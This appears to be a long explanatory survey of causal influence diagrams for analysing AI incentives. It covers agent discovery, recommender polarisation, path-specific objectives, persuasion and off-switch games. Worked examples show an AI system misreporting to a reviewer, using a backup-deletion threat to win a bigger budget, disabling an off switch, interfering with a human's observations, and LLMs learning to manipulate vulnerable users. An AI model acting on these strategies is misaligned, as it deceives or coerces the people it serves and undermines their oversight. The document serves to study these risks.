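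A diagram that draws a mechanism as an ordinary variable can be misread. Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied systems whose actions a human can override. They drew the decision rule as an ordinary node with an information link from the override, which a reader could take to mean that the system sees each override before it acts. Kenton and colleagues redraw the diagram so that the system sees only the current state when it acts, and its decision rule responds to the mechanism by which people override it.

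### Finding the decisions and utilities

The procedure has two steps.

1. **Draw the mechanised graph.** To check for an arrow from one node to another, the experimenter holds every other node fixed, varies the first node, and watches whether the second changes. After doing this for every pair, the experimenter labels some of the arrows between mechanisms as *terminal*.
2. **Read off the node types.** A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance nodes. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

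An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets two conditions. First, V's mechanism must still respond to W's mechanism when the experimenter stops W's children from responding to W, which shows that W matters for its own sake. Second, V's mechanism must stop responding to W's mechanism when the experimenter stops V's children from responding to V, which shows that V adapts because of its consequences.

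For the mouse, the arrow from the cheese's mechanism passes both checks. The first check has nothing to cut off, because finding the cheese has no children in the graph. For the second, if the mouse's position stops depending on its choice, the choice no longer affects whether it finds the cheese, and the rule stops responding. The arrow from the ice's mechanism fails the first check, because the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice if reaching a square doesn't affect finding the cheese. Position is therefore a chance node, and finding the cheese is the utility. In the recommender example, the same procedure makes the post a decision, the clicks a utility, and the later opinion a chance node.

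Kenton and colleagues prove that the two steps recover the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Every agent responds optimally, in every situation, to every change the experimenter makes.
- An agent with several equally good decision rules always picks among them in the same order, so it never switches without a reason.
- The experimenter can give any variable any deterministic rule.
- Terminal arrows enter only the mechanisms of decisions.
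- Each agent's decisions and utilities connect to one another and not to those of other agents.

The last assumption rules out some cases that matter for AI safety. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot share one utility, and the procedure incorrectly merges them into a single agent. The procedure also mislabels an agent's decision and utility as chance nodes when the agent can affect its utility only by changing how someone else responds to its decision rule, as with a threat.

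Few experimenters could change how all of a recommender's users respond to posts and then wait for the system to adapt. The experiments are easier to run in software simulations, and Kenton and colleagues also intend them as thought experiments to help an analyst decide which diagram is right. A later abstract, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, qualifies the claim to find agents from data with the words "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

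### Frozen policies and the training that made them

Many trained systems fail the test after training ends. Kenton and colleagues compare them to a thermostat. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so it is not an agent on its own. But designers who knew about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes the test.

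Suppose engineers train the recommender with the original numbers, so that it learns to polarise, and then freeze its policy. Users later become harder to sway, and a polarising post makes two in ten of them extreme instead of six. Polarising now yields 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48, less than the calm post's 0.54. The frozen policy still polarises, but retraining would produce one that posts calm content. The decision rule responds to how users react only if the analyst counts the training process as part of the system.

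The incentives in a diagram of such a recommender therefore describe what training selects for. The frozen policy fails the test but is still harmful, because it polarises users.

Some systems also adapt after training. MacDermott and colleagues note that a language model can learn some things from its prompt, and they treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. An experimenter could measure how quickly a system adapts, how much performance it loses after a change, and which changes it can cope with. A yes-or-no label of "agent" leaves out these differences, and may depend on whether the experimenter waits a minute or a month for the system to adapt.

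One objection is that a trained system may pursue something other than its training reward. Suppose that in training, the posts that earned the most clicks were always the ones users spent longest reading, and that the trained recommender plans to increase reading time. If an experimenter changes which posts earn clicks and repeats the training, the result is a different policy, so by the test, clicks are the utility. If the experimenter instead tells the trained recommender that clicks and reading time no longer go together, it chooses posts that increase reading time, so by the test, reading time is the utility.

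Both diagrams are accurate, but they describe different systems and may imply different incentives. If lonely users read longer but don't click more, only the trained recommender has an incentive to make people lonely. An analyst who takes the utility node from the training reward would miss this incentive. The test could reveal it, but only in a system that still adapts after training.

### The actor and the critic

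In an *actor-critic* system, a reinforcement learner has two parts. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* estimates how much reward each action would bring. Kenton and colleagues model a version with a single time step. The actor's utility Y is the critic's estimate for the action the actor chose. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward, so the critic does best when its estimates are accurate. The arrows run as follows:

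- action → state → reward → critic's utility
- action → Y
- critic's estimates → Y → critic's utility

There is no arrow from the critic's estimates to the action. The actor learns over many rounds which actions the critic rates highly, so the connection is between their decision rules and appears only in the mechanised graph.

Suppose the recommender works like this and tries both kinds of post often enough for the critic to learn about them. The critic settles on an estimate of 0.54 for calm posts and 0.64 for polarising ones, so the actor chooses polarising posts. If users become harder to sway, as before, the critic lowers its estimate for polarising posts to 0.48 and the actor switches to calm ones. But if an engineer holds the critic's estimates at their old values, the actor keeps choosing polarising posts however users react. The actor's rule therefore responds to how posts affect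 opinion only through the critic's rule, which responds directly.

An analyst could draw this system in at least three ways.

| Diagram | Nodes marked as decisions | Verdict on state and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Critic as the only agent | Critic's estimates | No control incentive |
| Actor and critic as two agents | Action and critic's estimates | Single-agent criterion does not apply |
| Whole system as one agent | Action | Control incentive possible on both |

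In the diagram with the critic as the only agent, the action is a chance node. The only directed path from the estimates to the critic's utility runs through Y, so the diagram rules out an instrumental control incentive on the state or the reward. Yet the system as a whole steers the state to get reward. According to Kenton and colleagues, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this example with them privately in 2019. He questioned whether causal influence diagrams could be used to analyse incentives reliably if a diagram that seemed reasonable could lead to this conclusion.

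Kenton and colleagues reply that this diagram is wrong and that their test would have shown it. A chance node's rule is supposed to be fixed, but the actor's rule changes when the critic's does. The test identifies two agents in the system, so the path criterion from *Agent Incentives* doesn't apply, because it covers only diagrams with a single decision.

An analyst who checked the actor and the critic separately would find no incentive in either, even though together they polarise users. The path from the action to the actor's utility doesn't go through the state or the reward, and neither does the path from the estimates to the critic's utility. Kenton and colleagues conclude that systems with several agents need a new concept of incentive that captures the agents' joint influence.

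The third diagram leaves out the critic and keeps only action → state → reward, with the reward as the utility. Both the state and the reward lie on a path from decision to utility, so the diagram admits a control incentive on each. Kenton and colleagues consider this diagram accurate, though less detailed than the other two. It is the only one of the three for which the existing criterion gives the right result.

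This reply addresses the example but not all of Christiano's worry. To reject the critic-only diagram, an analyst has to know how the actor's rule would respond to changes in the critic, which the diagram does not show.

### A recommender that earns reward for predicted clicks

The same difficulty affects the proposal in *Agent Incentives* to reward a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinion. In that diagram, the user's later opinion has no arrow to the predicted clicks, so the recommender has no incentive to control that opinion. Everitt and colleagues caution that the model must predict whether the original user would click, without including the effect of opinion changes from earlier posts.

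Kenton and colleagues show how much this caveat matters. Engineers commonly fit such a model to data on past users, whose opinions had already shifted in response to what they read. If people reacted differently to posts, the data would be different, and so would the rule that predicts clicks from a post and a user profile. The mechanised graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism of the later opinion to the mechanism of the predicted clicks, and another from there to the recommender's decision rule.

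The earlier numbers, in which an extreme opinion adds 0.4 to the click chance and a calm post adds 0.1, show the effect.

| Users in the model's data | Predicted clicks, calm post | Predicted clicks, polarising post | Recommender's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users whose opinion is still moderate | 0.50 | 0.40 | Calm |
| Influenced users, 0.6 chance that a polarising post makes them extreme | 0.54 | 0.64 | Polarising |
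| Influenced users, 0.2 chance that a polarising post makes them extreme | 0.54 | 0.48 | Calm |

With a model of moderate users, the recommender posts calm content however strongly polarising posts affect people. With a model fitted to influenced users, the predictions equal the actual click rates, so the recommender chooses the same posts as one rewarded for real clicks. Its policy therefore responds to how posts influence users. When the chance that a polarising post makes someone extreme falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the engineers refit the model, the recommender switches from polarising to calm posts. The switch happens at 0.35, where both kinds of post have a predicted click rate of 0.54.

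This doesn't contradict the theorem in *Agent Incentives*. Once the engineers have fitted the model, a polarising post earns 0.64 whatever happens to the current user's opinion. Both sides of the definition are equal, so there is no instrumental control incentive. But the recommender still polarises users, because polarising worked on the people in the data.

The polarisation is also more than a side effect, because the policy changes if the posts' effect on opinion is reduced. In the earlier side-effect example, the policy would have stayed the same, because opinion had no influence on clicks. Kenton and colleagues propose this kind of adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence.

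To address their own caveat, Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone. This removes the influence of earlier posts, but it would not be enough in the numerical example, where a single post changes the user's opinion before the click. There, engineers would have to fit the model only to users who were still moderate after reading the post. The estimates would then be biased if people who resist polarising posts also differ in how readily they click.

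Kenton and colleagues write that the dispute casts doubt on graphical incentive analysis, because two readings of the same diagram lead to different conclusions. They say an analyst can trust the ordinary diagram only when no arrows enter the mechanisms of its chance and utility nodes, which means that only decision rules may respond to changes in other mechanisms. They consider this condition reasonable in many settings, since researchers often assume that mechanisms are independent.

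The assumption is least safe for components that engineers fit to data, including user models and learned reward functions. If a change in people's behaviour would change the rule that refitting produces, the ordinary diagram leaves out a dependence that may matter. Kenton and colleagues leave extending the path criteria to such cases for future work.

### Removing a path from the objective

The intended reading of the predicted-clicks proposal, Kenton and colleagues suggest, is the one set out by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Farquhar and colleagues start from what they call *delicate state*, a part of the world for which it is hard to specify a good reward and which is vulnerable to deliberate influence. A user's political beliefs are an example. Instead of deciding which beliefs to reward, the designers train the system on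 the effects its actions have by all paths that avoid the delicate state. Up to a constant, each action a then has the score

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}.$$

This is the utility that results if the system takes action a now and follows policy π later, while the delicate state Z takes the values it would have had after a default action ā. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the graph for this objective admits no instrumental control incentive on Z, because it has no path from the action to Z.

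In the recommender, suppose the user's opinion is the delicate state and a calm post is the default. Using the earlier figures, a calm post scores 0.54 and a polarising post scores 0.44 when its effect on opinion is excluded. The system therefore posts calm content, although polarising posts would bring in more real clicks.

The designers have to decide where the default values come from. Farquhar and colleagues describe three options:

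- a *policy baseline*, which simulates what the delicate state would be if a trusted policy were in charge;
- a *state baseline*, which uses a rule for how the delicate state tends to change over time;
- a *fixed state*, which keeps the delicate state at its initial value.

The predicted-clicks proposal can be interpreted as holding the user's state fixed, with the model representing the user as they were at the start. If the designers instead use the state that the system's actions produce, they get back the ordinary reward. A model fitted to influenced users does this, so its predictions match the real click rates.

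The choice of default can change what the system does. Suppose moderate users click on a calm post with probability 0.5 and a polarising one with probability 0.4, while for extreme users the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.8 respectively.

| Default for the user's opinion | Chance that the opinion is extreme | Score of a calm post | Score of a polarising post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays moderate | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
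| As after a calm post | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| As after a polarising post | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Under the last default, the system polarises users, even though changing their opinions doesn't raise its score. It treats users as if they will hold extreme views anyway and shows them what people with those views click on.

This example also shows a limit of the adaptation test. If polarising posts made only two in ten users extreme, the last row would change to 0.54 for calm posts and 0.48 for polarising ones, and the system would switch to calm posts. Its decision rule responds to how posts affect opinion, but only because the default opinion is different. A path from the opinion's mechanism to the decision rule is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the system is using its influence over users.

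Farquhar and colleagues use a small simulated world to illustrate the difference between exploiting a delicate state and responding to it. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets 10. An agent with a path-specific objective, which treats the person's position as delicate, takes the long route. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short route, because it still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

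The second experiment used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. All three kinds of default slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing recommendation accuracy. None stopped the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, which changes their preferences whether or not it has an incentive to change them.

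Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method is safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already encounter many competing influences. But the content that most interests a user may also radicalise them. They think stability is hard to prove.

The objective is also difficult to estimate because, without further assumptions, no real-world experiment can determine path-specific effects that take more than one time step. Designers can calculate these effects in a simulation, but they must still choose the variables and draw a causal graph, and an objective built on the wrong graph may block the wrong path.

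### Node types depend on the variables

The labels the adaptation test gives depend on which variables are in the graph. Kenton and colleagues use the example of a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its reading is correct. When the graph includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the reading is its utility, because the designer would draw a different blueprint if the temperature scale changed.

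If the analyst leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. Its mechanism used to be the rule for turning a blueprint into a thermometer, which does not depend on the temperature scale. Now its mechanism is the tendency to produce one kind of thermometer or another, which does depend on the scale. If the analyst keeps the blueprint and leaves out correctness, the thermometer becomes the utility, as though the designer wanted that particular instrument for its own sake.

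In general, when an analyst omits a decision, its children in the graph are labelled as decisions instead, and when the analyst omits a utility, its parents are labelled as utilities. For example, removing clicks from the recommender diagram would turn the user's later opinion into a utility. The diagram would still admit a control incentive on opinion, but it would suggest that the system values extreme opinions for their own sake. A designer who believed this might try to change the system's goals when it would be better to change how it earns reward from clicks.

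MacDermott and colleagues likewise treat agency as relative to the variables in the model. In their example, a man waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he is no longer an agent in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around the garden. Whether a person counts as an agent in a diagram of an AI system also depends on which of the diagram's variables that person can affect.

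The user model, which predicts clicks, can also change type. In the diagram from *Agent Incentives*, its predictions are not a decision. The rule that generates them responds to users' behaviour, but it would do so even if nothing depended on the predictions, so the arrow into their mechanism is not terminal. If the analyst adds a node for the prediction error that engineers minimise when they fit the model, the predictions now adapt because of a consequence in the diagram, and the test labels them a decision with accuracy as the utility. The user model is then a critic and the recommender an actor, so the single-agent criterion that the proposal passed no longer applies.

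## Modelling the human as a fixed process or as a strategic agent

An analyst can draw a person in a causal influence diagram as a chance node or as a decision node. A chance node gives the person a fixed rule, so a given report leads to the same probability of approval whatever policy the system follows. With a decision node, the analyst adds a utility node for the person and assumes that the person picks a rule to serve it, given what they observe through the information links and what they expect the system to do.

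A person who has goals can still be modelled as a chance node. A clerk who approves every form with the right stamp may care a great deal about fraud, but a chance node will predict the approvals for as long as the habit lasts. Under the adaptation test, the clerk counts as an agent if they would drop the habit on learning that the system had begun to stamp forms indiscriminately. People usually pass this test, because it is easy to tell them in ordinary language that the consequences of their actions have changed. But Kenton and colleagues also write that people can be "manipulable like tools" in some contexts, and someone who never hears of a change has no reason to adapt to it.

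Published diagrams model the human both ways. In their comparison of safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues treat the human feedback in reward modelling as the output of a fixed process, whereas they treat the human's actions in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as decisions. In their diagram of debate, where two AI systems argue and a user picks the winner, only the two systems have decision nodes. They also tried treating older AI systems that help people give feedback as agents, but this complicated the diagram without adding much insight, so they made those systems part of the process that generates the feedback.

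### Why the other policies have to stay fixed

The path criterion covers only diagrams with one decision. Working out whether an incentive exists requires a rule for every other variable, and a second decision node has no rule until someone chooses a policy for it. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways around this in their post on incentives. The analyst can assume that everyone else follows a fixed policy, which turns their decisions into chance nodes. The analyst can also combine several decisions into one that sets all their rules at once, but only if they belong to a single agent.

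Holding the other parties' policies fixed can give the wrong answer, because most incentive concepts involve a hypothetical change, such as giving the system an extra observation, and the other parties may react to it. Everitt and colleagues mention an adversary who behaves more cautiously after learning that the system has more information. They add that extra information can lower a party's expected utility.

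Suppose a dealer owns a painting that is equally likely to be genuine or fake, and nobody can tell which. A genuine one is worth 8 to the dealer and 10 to a collector, and a fake is worth nothing to either. They will trade at a price of 4.5, since the painting is worth 4 on average to him and 5 to her. Then an expert tells the dealer which it is. An analyst who draws the collector as a chance node assumes that she goes on buying as before. The dealer would then keep a genuine painting and sell a fake, for an expected payoff of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 6.25, so the analyst would value the information at 1.75. But a collector who knows about the expert will realise that the dealer now sells only fakes, and she will stop buying. The dealer then keeps a painting worth 4 to him on average, so the value of the information is actually negative, at −0.5.

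### One report in three models

Misreporting raises the same problem. A system examines a project, which is good with probability 0.3, and reports "good" or "bad" to a reviewer who sees only the report. The system earns 1 if the reviewer approves the project. The reviewer gains 1 from approving a good project, loses 1 from approving a bad one, and gets 0 from declining. The diagram has the path report → approval → system's utility.

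In the first model, the reviewer is a chance node that approves 90% of projects with a "good" report and 10% of those with a "bad" one. An honest system gets approval with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, and a system that always reports "good" gets it with probability 0.9. Under the path criterion, an instrumental control incentive on approval is possible, and with these numbers it is present and large. On average, the reviewer gains 0.20 with an honest system and loses 0.36 with one that always reports "good".

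Now suppose the reviewer is modelled as a decision node and knows the system's objective, but the system can't commit to a way of reporting. If "good" reports led to approval more often than "bad" ones, the system would always report "good". Its reports would then carry no information, and the reviewer would face an expected loss of 0.4 from approving. If both reports led to approval equally often, at least one of them would leave the chance of a good project at 0.3 or lower. She would decline after that report, and therefore after both. Either way, she never approves a project. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, give this as the only equilibrium outcome of an equivalent game between a prosecutor and a judge, where an equilibrium is a pair of rules that are each best given the other. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) gives the intuition that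 a judge who knows the prosecutor always claims guilt attaches no meaning to the claim.

The path from report to utility is still in the diagram, but misreporting gains the system nothing. If the analyst fixes the reviewer's rule at "never approve", the system's utility is zero whatever it reports, so it has no instrumental control incentive. This does not make the system safe to rely on, because it has no reason to be honest either. The reviewer ignores its reports because it would lie if she acted on them. If she could trust it to be honest, both would gain 0.3.

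The third model lets the system commit to a reporting rule that the reviewer knows. It comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), in which a prosecutor designs an investigation and must by law report its full outcome. In the project example, the system's best rule is to call every good project good, along with 3/7 of the bad ones. Good projects make up 0.3 of all projects, and bad projects called good make up 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3, so a project reported as good is equally likely to be good or bad. The reviewer expects neither a gain nor a loss from approving it, and she approves on the usual assumption that ties go in the system's favour. The system therefore obtains approval with probability 0.6. If it called any more bad projects good, she would decline every project reported as good.

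| Model of the reviewer | System's best reporting rule | Chance of approval | Reviewer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Always "good" | 0.9 | −0.36 |
| Strategic, no commitment | None better than another | 0 | 0 |
| Strategic, reporting rule known | "Good" for all good projects and 3/7 of bad ones | 0.6 | 0 |

In the third model, the reviewer is fully rational and knows exactly how the system misleads her. She still approves twice as many projects as are good, and does no better than if she declined everything. A strategic reviewer therefore protects herself from losses but may not benefit much from the system.

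The committed rule also shows the problem with fixing the reviewer's policy at its observed value. An analyst would see her approve every "good" report. If that policy were fixed, the system would do best to call everything good and get approval every time. The 3/7 rule gets approval only 60% of the time, so it isn't optimal by the single-agent definition. It is the best rule only because the reviewer would change her policy if the system lied more.

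An analyst may not know whether a system can commit. Kamenica and Lin show that, with finitely many states and actions and apart from rare coincidences in the preferences, commitment helps the sender if and only if the best rule it could commit to involves randomising, as the 3/7 rule does. If that rule doesn't randomise, the sender can do equally well without commitment, and the analyst doesn't need to know which model is right. That won't happen often in problems like this one. With two actions and many possible states, commitment helps the sender for about three quarters of all preference combinations.

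Some systems can commit only in part. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers reports that follow an official rule with some probability and otherwise contain whatever the sender likes, where the receiver can't tell which kind they have received. Suppose the official rule governs 80% of the system's reports and the system always says "good" in the rest. Under the official rule, the system can then call 2/7 of bad projects good, because the overall share of bad projects called good is 0.8 × 2/7 + 0.2 = 3/7, and it still obtains approval 60% of the time. If the official rule governs less than 4/7 of the reports, the uncontrolled ones mix too many bad projects in with the good, and the reviewer declines everything.

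An AI system probably comes closest to commitment when it is a frozen policy that many people use. The policy can't adjust itself to exploit users' trust, and users can learn from its record how it reports. If developers keep whichever version earns the most approval from users who have had time to adapt, the developers are in effect choosing among reporting rules that users already know, and the third model describes what they are selecting for.

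### Influence without a path

In the project example, the system's report influences approval along a path in the diagram, and its reporting rule also influences the reviewer's rule. The second kind of influence can exist without the first. Kenton and colleagues describe a game between two agents, A and B, in which A's decision affects only B's utility, while B's decision affects A's utility. No directed path leads from A's decision to A's utility. But A's decision rule affects B's decision rule, which affects B's decision and, through it, A's utility.

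Suppose a manager decides whether to give a system a job, and the system then decides how carefully to do it. The system's utility is 1 if it gets the job, regardless of how carefully it works. The manager gains 1 from careful work and loses 1 from careless work. Because the level of care comes after the job decision and has no path to the system's utility, the path criterion rules out every instrumental control incentive. But if the manager knows in advance how the system works, only a careful system gets the job.

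The same structure also allows threats. Suppose the system runs the manager's backups, and she knows its rule is to delete them if she refuses to increase its budget. The increase would lower her utility by 0.2 and losing the backups would lower it by 1, so she agrees to the increase. Deleting the backups would not raise the system's utility, and no path criterion would flag it. A missing path shows only that the system gains nothing by making a particular decision once other people's rules are fixed. The system can still gain from being known to follow a certain rule.

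Kenton and colleagues exclude this kind of strategy by assumption and leave open which systems would learn to use it. In the threat example, a system that made a new decision after a refusal would have no reason to delete anything, so the threat's effect depends largely on whether the manager believes the system's policy is fixed.

### When the human and the system share a goal

The reviewer and the system in the project example want different things. In an assistance game (the more recent name for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the human and the robot share a utility, but only the human knows what it depends on. Kenton and colleagues' procedure wrongly merges the two into one agent, although they believe the underlying mechanised graph is accurate. They suggest that a condition on the arrows between decision rules might separate the human from the robot. The human's best way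 of signalling depends on how the robot interprets signals, and vice versa, so these arrows form a cycle. A single agent that remembers enough of what it has seen and done would not have such a cycle.

The one-agent reading can help find the best pair of policies when the human and the robot share a utility. A single agent making all the decisions would choose the same pair if it had to make each decision with only the information available there. But under that reading, we can't ask whether the robot lets the human overrule it.

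*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies that question. A robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, but it is unsure whether the action is good for her.

Suppose the action is good with probability 0.7, with a gain of 1 if it is good and a loss of 1 if it isn't. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. If the human is a chance node who allows the action with probability p regardless of whether it is good, waiting is worth 0.4p, which is never more than 0.4. The robot then has no reason to wait and, unless p is 1, has a reason to disable the switch. If the human instead allows the action exactly when it is good, waiting is worth 0.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues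 prove that the robot never does worse by waiting for a rational human, and does strictly better if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

They describe the contrast as one between a chance node and a decision node. But the rational human in this game also follows a fixed rule, because she knows whether the action is good and her best answer doesn't depend on the robot's policy. An analyst could draw her as a chance node and still find that the robot should wait, provided the diagram has an arrow from the value of the action to her choice. Without that arrow, waiting is pointless. So when a diagram implies that a system would resist correction, it is worth checking whether the analyst has left out what the human knows.

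The human's reliability matters too. If she makes the right choice with probability c, waiting is worth 0.7c − 0.3(1 − c) = c − 0.3. This exceeds 0.4 only if c is above 0.7, so the robot defers only if she is right more often than its own best guess would be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model her mistakes with the formula

$$\Pr(\text{allow} \mid U_a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U_a/\beta}},$$

where U_a is the action's utility and β measures how erratic she is. At β = 0 she is rational, and as β grows her choices approach coin tosses. In the example, the robot waits as long as β is below about 1.18.

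A robot that is certain of what the human wants gains nothing by asking, and it will defer only to someone who never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this as a flaw only in some cases. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But it is a serious problem when an adult is trying to stop a robot that is wrongly confident in its own judgement. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) object that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' analysis isn't fully game-theoretic, because it models the human as an irrational player and calculates the robot's best action only under unrealistic assumptions about the probabilities.

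### When neither side knows everything

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that a robot should sometimes bypass the human even when it has the right goal and she is perfectly rational.

In their example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that is equally likely to be legacy (made for version 1.0) or modern (made for version 2.0), and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0 to both of them, and running it gives both the following payoffs.

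| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing what kind of code it is. She refuses on version 1.0, where saying yes would lose her 1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it would gain her 2 on average. The average payoff over all four combinations is (5 − 1)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking, since the worst outcome is a loss of 1, and asks only about modern code, which can crash the computer. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and Garber and colleagues report that no other pair of policies does as well.

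Here it matters that the user is strategic, because she can infer something about the code from the fact that the assistant asks. If the assistant instead asked only about legacy code, the user should agree on version 1.0 and refuse on version 2.0, the opposite of her rule above.

| Assistant's policy | When the user agrees | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Run everything without asking | Never asked | 0.50 |
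| Run modern code, ask about legacy code | Version 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Ask about everything | Version 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Run legacy code, ask about modern code | Version 2.0 | 1.75 |

An analyst might observe users under the policy worth 0.75 and then draw them as a chance node that always follows the rule they used there. The analyst would then find no better policy for the assistant, because reaching 1.75 requires both the assistant and the users to change.

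Garber and colleagues show that the assistant can always defer if the user has all the relevant information that the assistant has. If instead the assistant has all the relevant information that the user has, it never needs to defer. Both results hold even if neither of them knows the full state of the world. In the file example, an assistant that told the user what kind of code it had could leave every decision to her, and the payoff would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

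An assistant can defer less when the user learns more. It can also defer less when it has less information itself, or when the two can exchange a limited number of messages. More information or communication never lowers the best payoff they can reach together, but reaching that payoff can then involve bypassing the user. All these results assume a single round, a rational user and no penalty for asking.

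With partial information, even an assistant that shares the human's goals can have a reason to control what the human sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with the human's observations, even when the human plays optimally. So giving the human and the system the same utility node isn't enough to rule out interference with oversight.

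### Training on feedback from users

Experiments on language models suggest that the fixed-human model often describes training well. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Further safety training and filtering out bad outputs with other language models helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation.

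Simulated users who rate answers in a fixed way are chance nodes, so it isn't surprising that the models exploited them. The models' targeting is more informative, and the project example shows why a system benefits from it. Suppose 2% of reviewers follow the fixed 90% and 10% rule, and the rest are strategic and know how the system reports to people like them.

- If the system has to treat everyone alike, its best choice is the 3/7 rule. Strategic reviewers approve 60% of projects and fixed ones 58%, for an average of 0.5996.
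- If it can tell the reviewers apart, it keeps the 3/7 rule for strategic reviewers and always reports "good" to fixed ones. The average rises to 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.606.

The system gains very little from targeting, but a good optimiser will still find this policy. Targeting raises the average loss per fixed reviewer from 0.04 to 0.36. If the system could not tell reviewers apart, lying to everyone would become the better policy only if about 65% of them were fixed. The crucial feature of the diagram is therefore the information link from the kind of reviewer to the report. An analyst who draws one "typical" user has no node for the kind of reviewer, and so cannot include this link.

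More careful evaluators would help, but only to a limited extent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) treats developers as agents with limited information, whose feedback can't depend directly on anything they don't observe. A system trained on such feedback may learn to report what it believes, or to give the answers its evaluators would judge true. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback during training is perfect.

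In the project example, suppose the reviewer's inspection happens to catch every fault in the training projects. A system that reports its own beliefs and one that predicts the inspection result would then give identical reports and earn identical rewards. They would differ only later, on a project with a fault that the inspection misses. Drawing the reviewer as a decision node doesn't solve this problem. She may know that both kinds of system are possible, but she can't tell from the training record which one she has.

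### Which model to use

A chance node is usually the better choice when people don't know what the system is optimising, or when they see the results of their choices too late to learn from them. The fixed reviewer's trust could be a habit from years of working with an honest system. If that system began to call every project good, each project she approved would be bad with probability 0.7. If she saw the outcomes straight away, she would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure among her first three approvals, and the chance node would soon be inaccurate. If projects took ten years to fail, it could stay accurate for a decade. Gradual shifts in political opinion are closer to the ten-year case, because the people affected may never notice them.

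Decision nodes suit auditors, regulators, competitors and attackers, who have the motive and the means to find out how a system behaves. The analyst then has to decide whether these parties can know the system's policy and rely on it. The known-rule model fits if developers publish a reporting policy that they can't easily depart from, or if a frozen model has a long public record. The model without commitment fits better if the system can change its behaviour as soon as people trust it. When it is unclear how far people adapt, it is safer to work out the consequences of a fixed response as well, because in the project example the system gains most from manipulation when the response is fixed.

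Many people act strategically on wrong beliefs. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that the system is honest and a 40% chance that it calls every project good. After a "good" report, she puts the probability of a good project at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 0.52, so she approves. If the system calls every project good, she approves them all and loses 0.4 on average, slightly more than the reviewer who acts out of habit. Drawing her as a decision node and assuming that she knows the system's policy would hide this risk.

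Others think strategically but underestimate how much another party's behaviour reveals about what that party knows, which game theorists call cursedness. Suppose the reviewer gives 20% weight to her original estimate of 0.3 and 80% to what the report implies. To persuade her, the system must make "good" reports right 55% of the time instead of 50%, which means calling only about 35% of bad projects good. She approves about 55% of projects and gains roughly 0.05 on average, whereas a rational reviewer gains nothing. People who are less than fully strategic can therefore end up worse or better off, depending on the mistake they make.

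An analyst can represent such people by giving the reviewer's trust in the system its own node. In the example with two possible kinds of system, she approves "good" reports if she puts the chance that the system is honest at 4/7 or higher. Her trust depends on the system's earlier reports, so a system that cares about later approvals may gain by being honest until she trusts it. That incentive appears only in a diagram that covers more than one report.

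## Choosing how many time steps to draw

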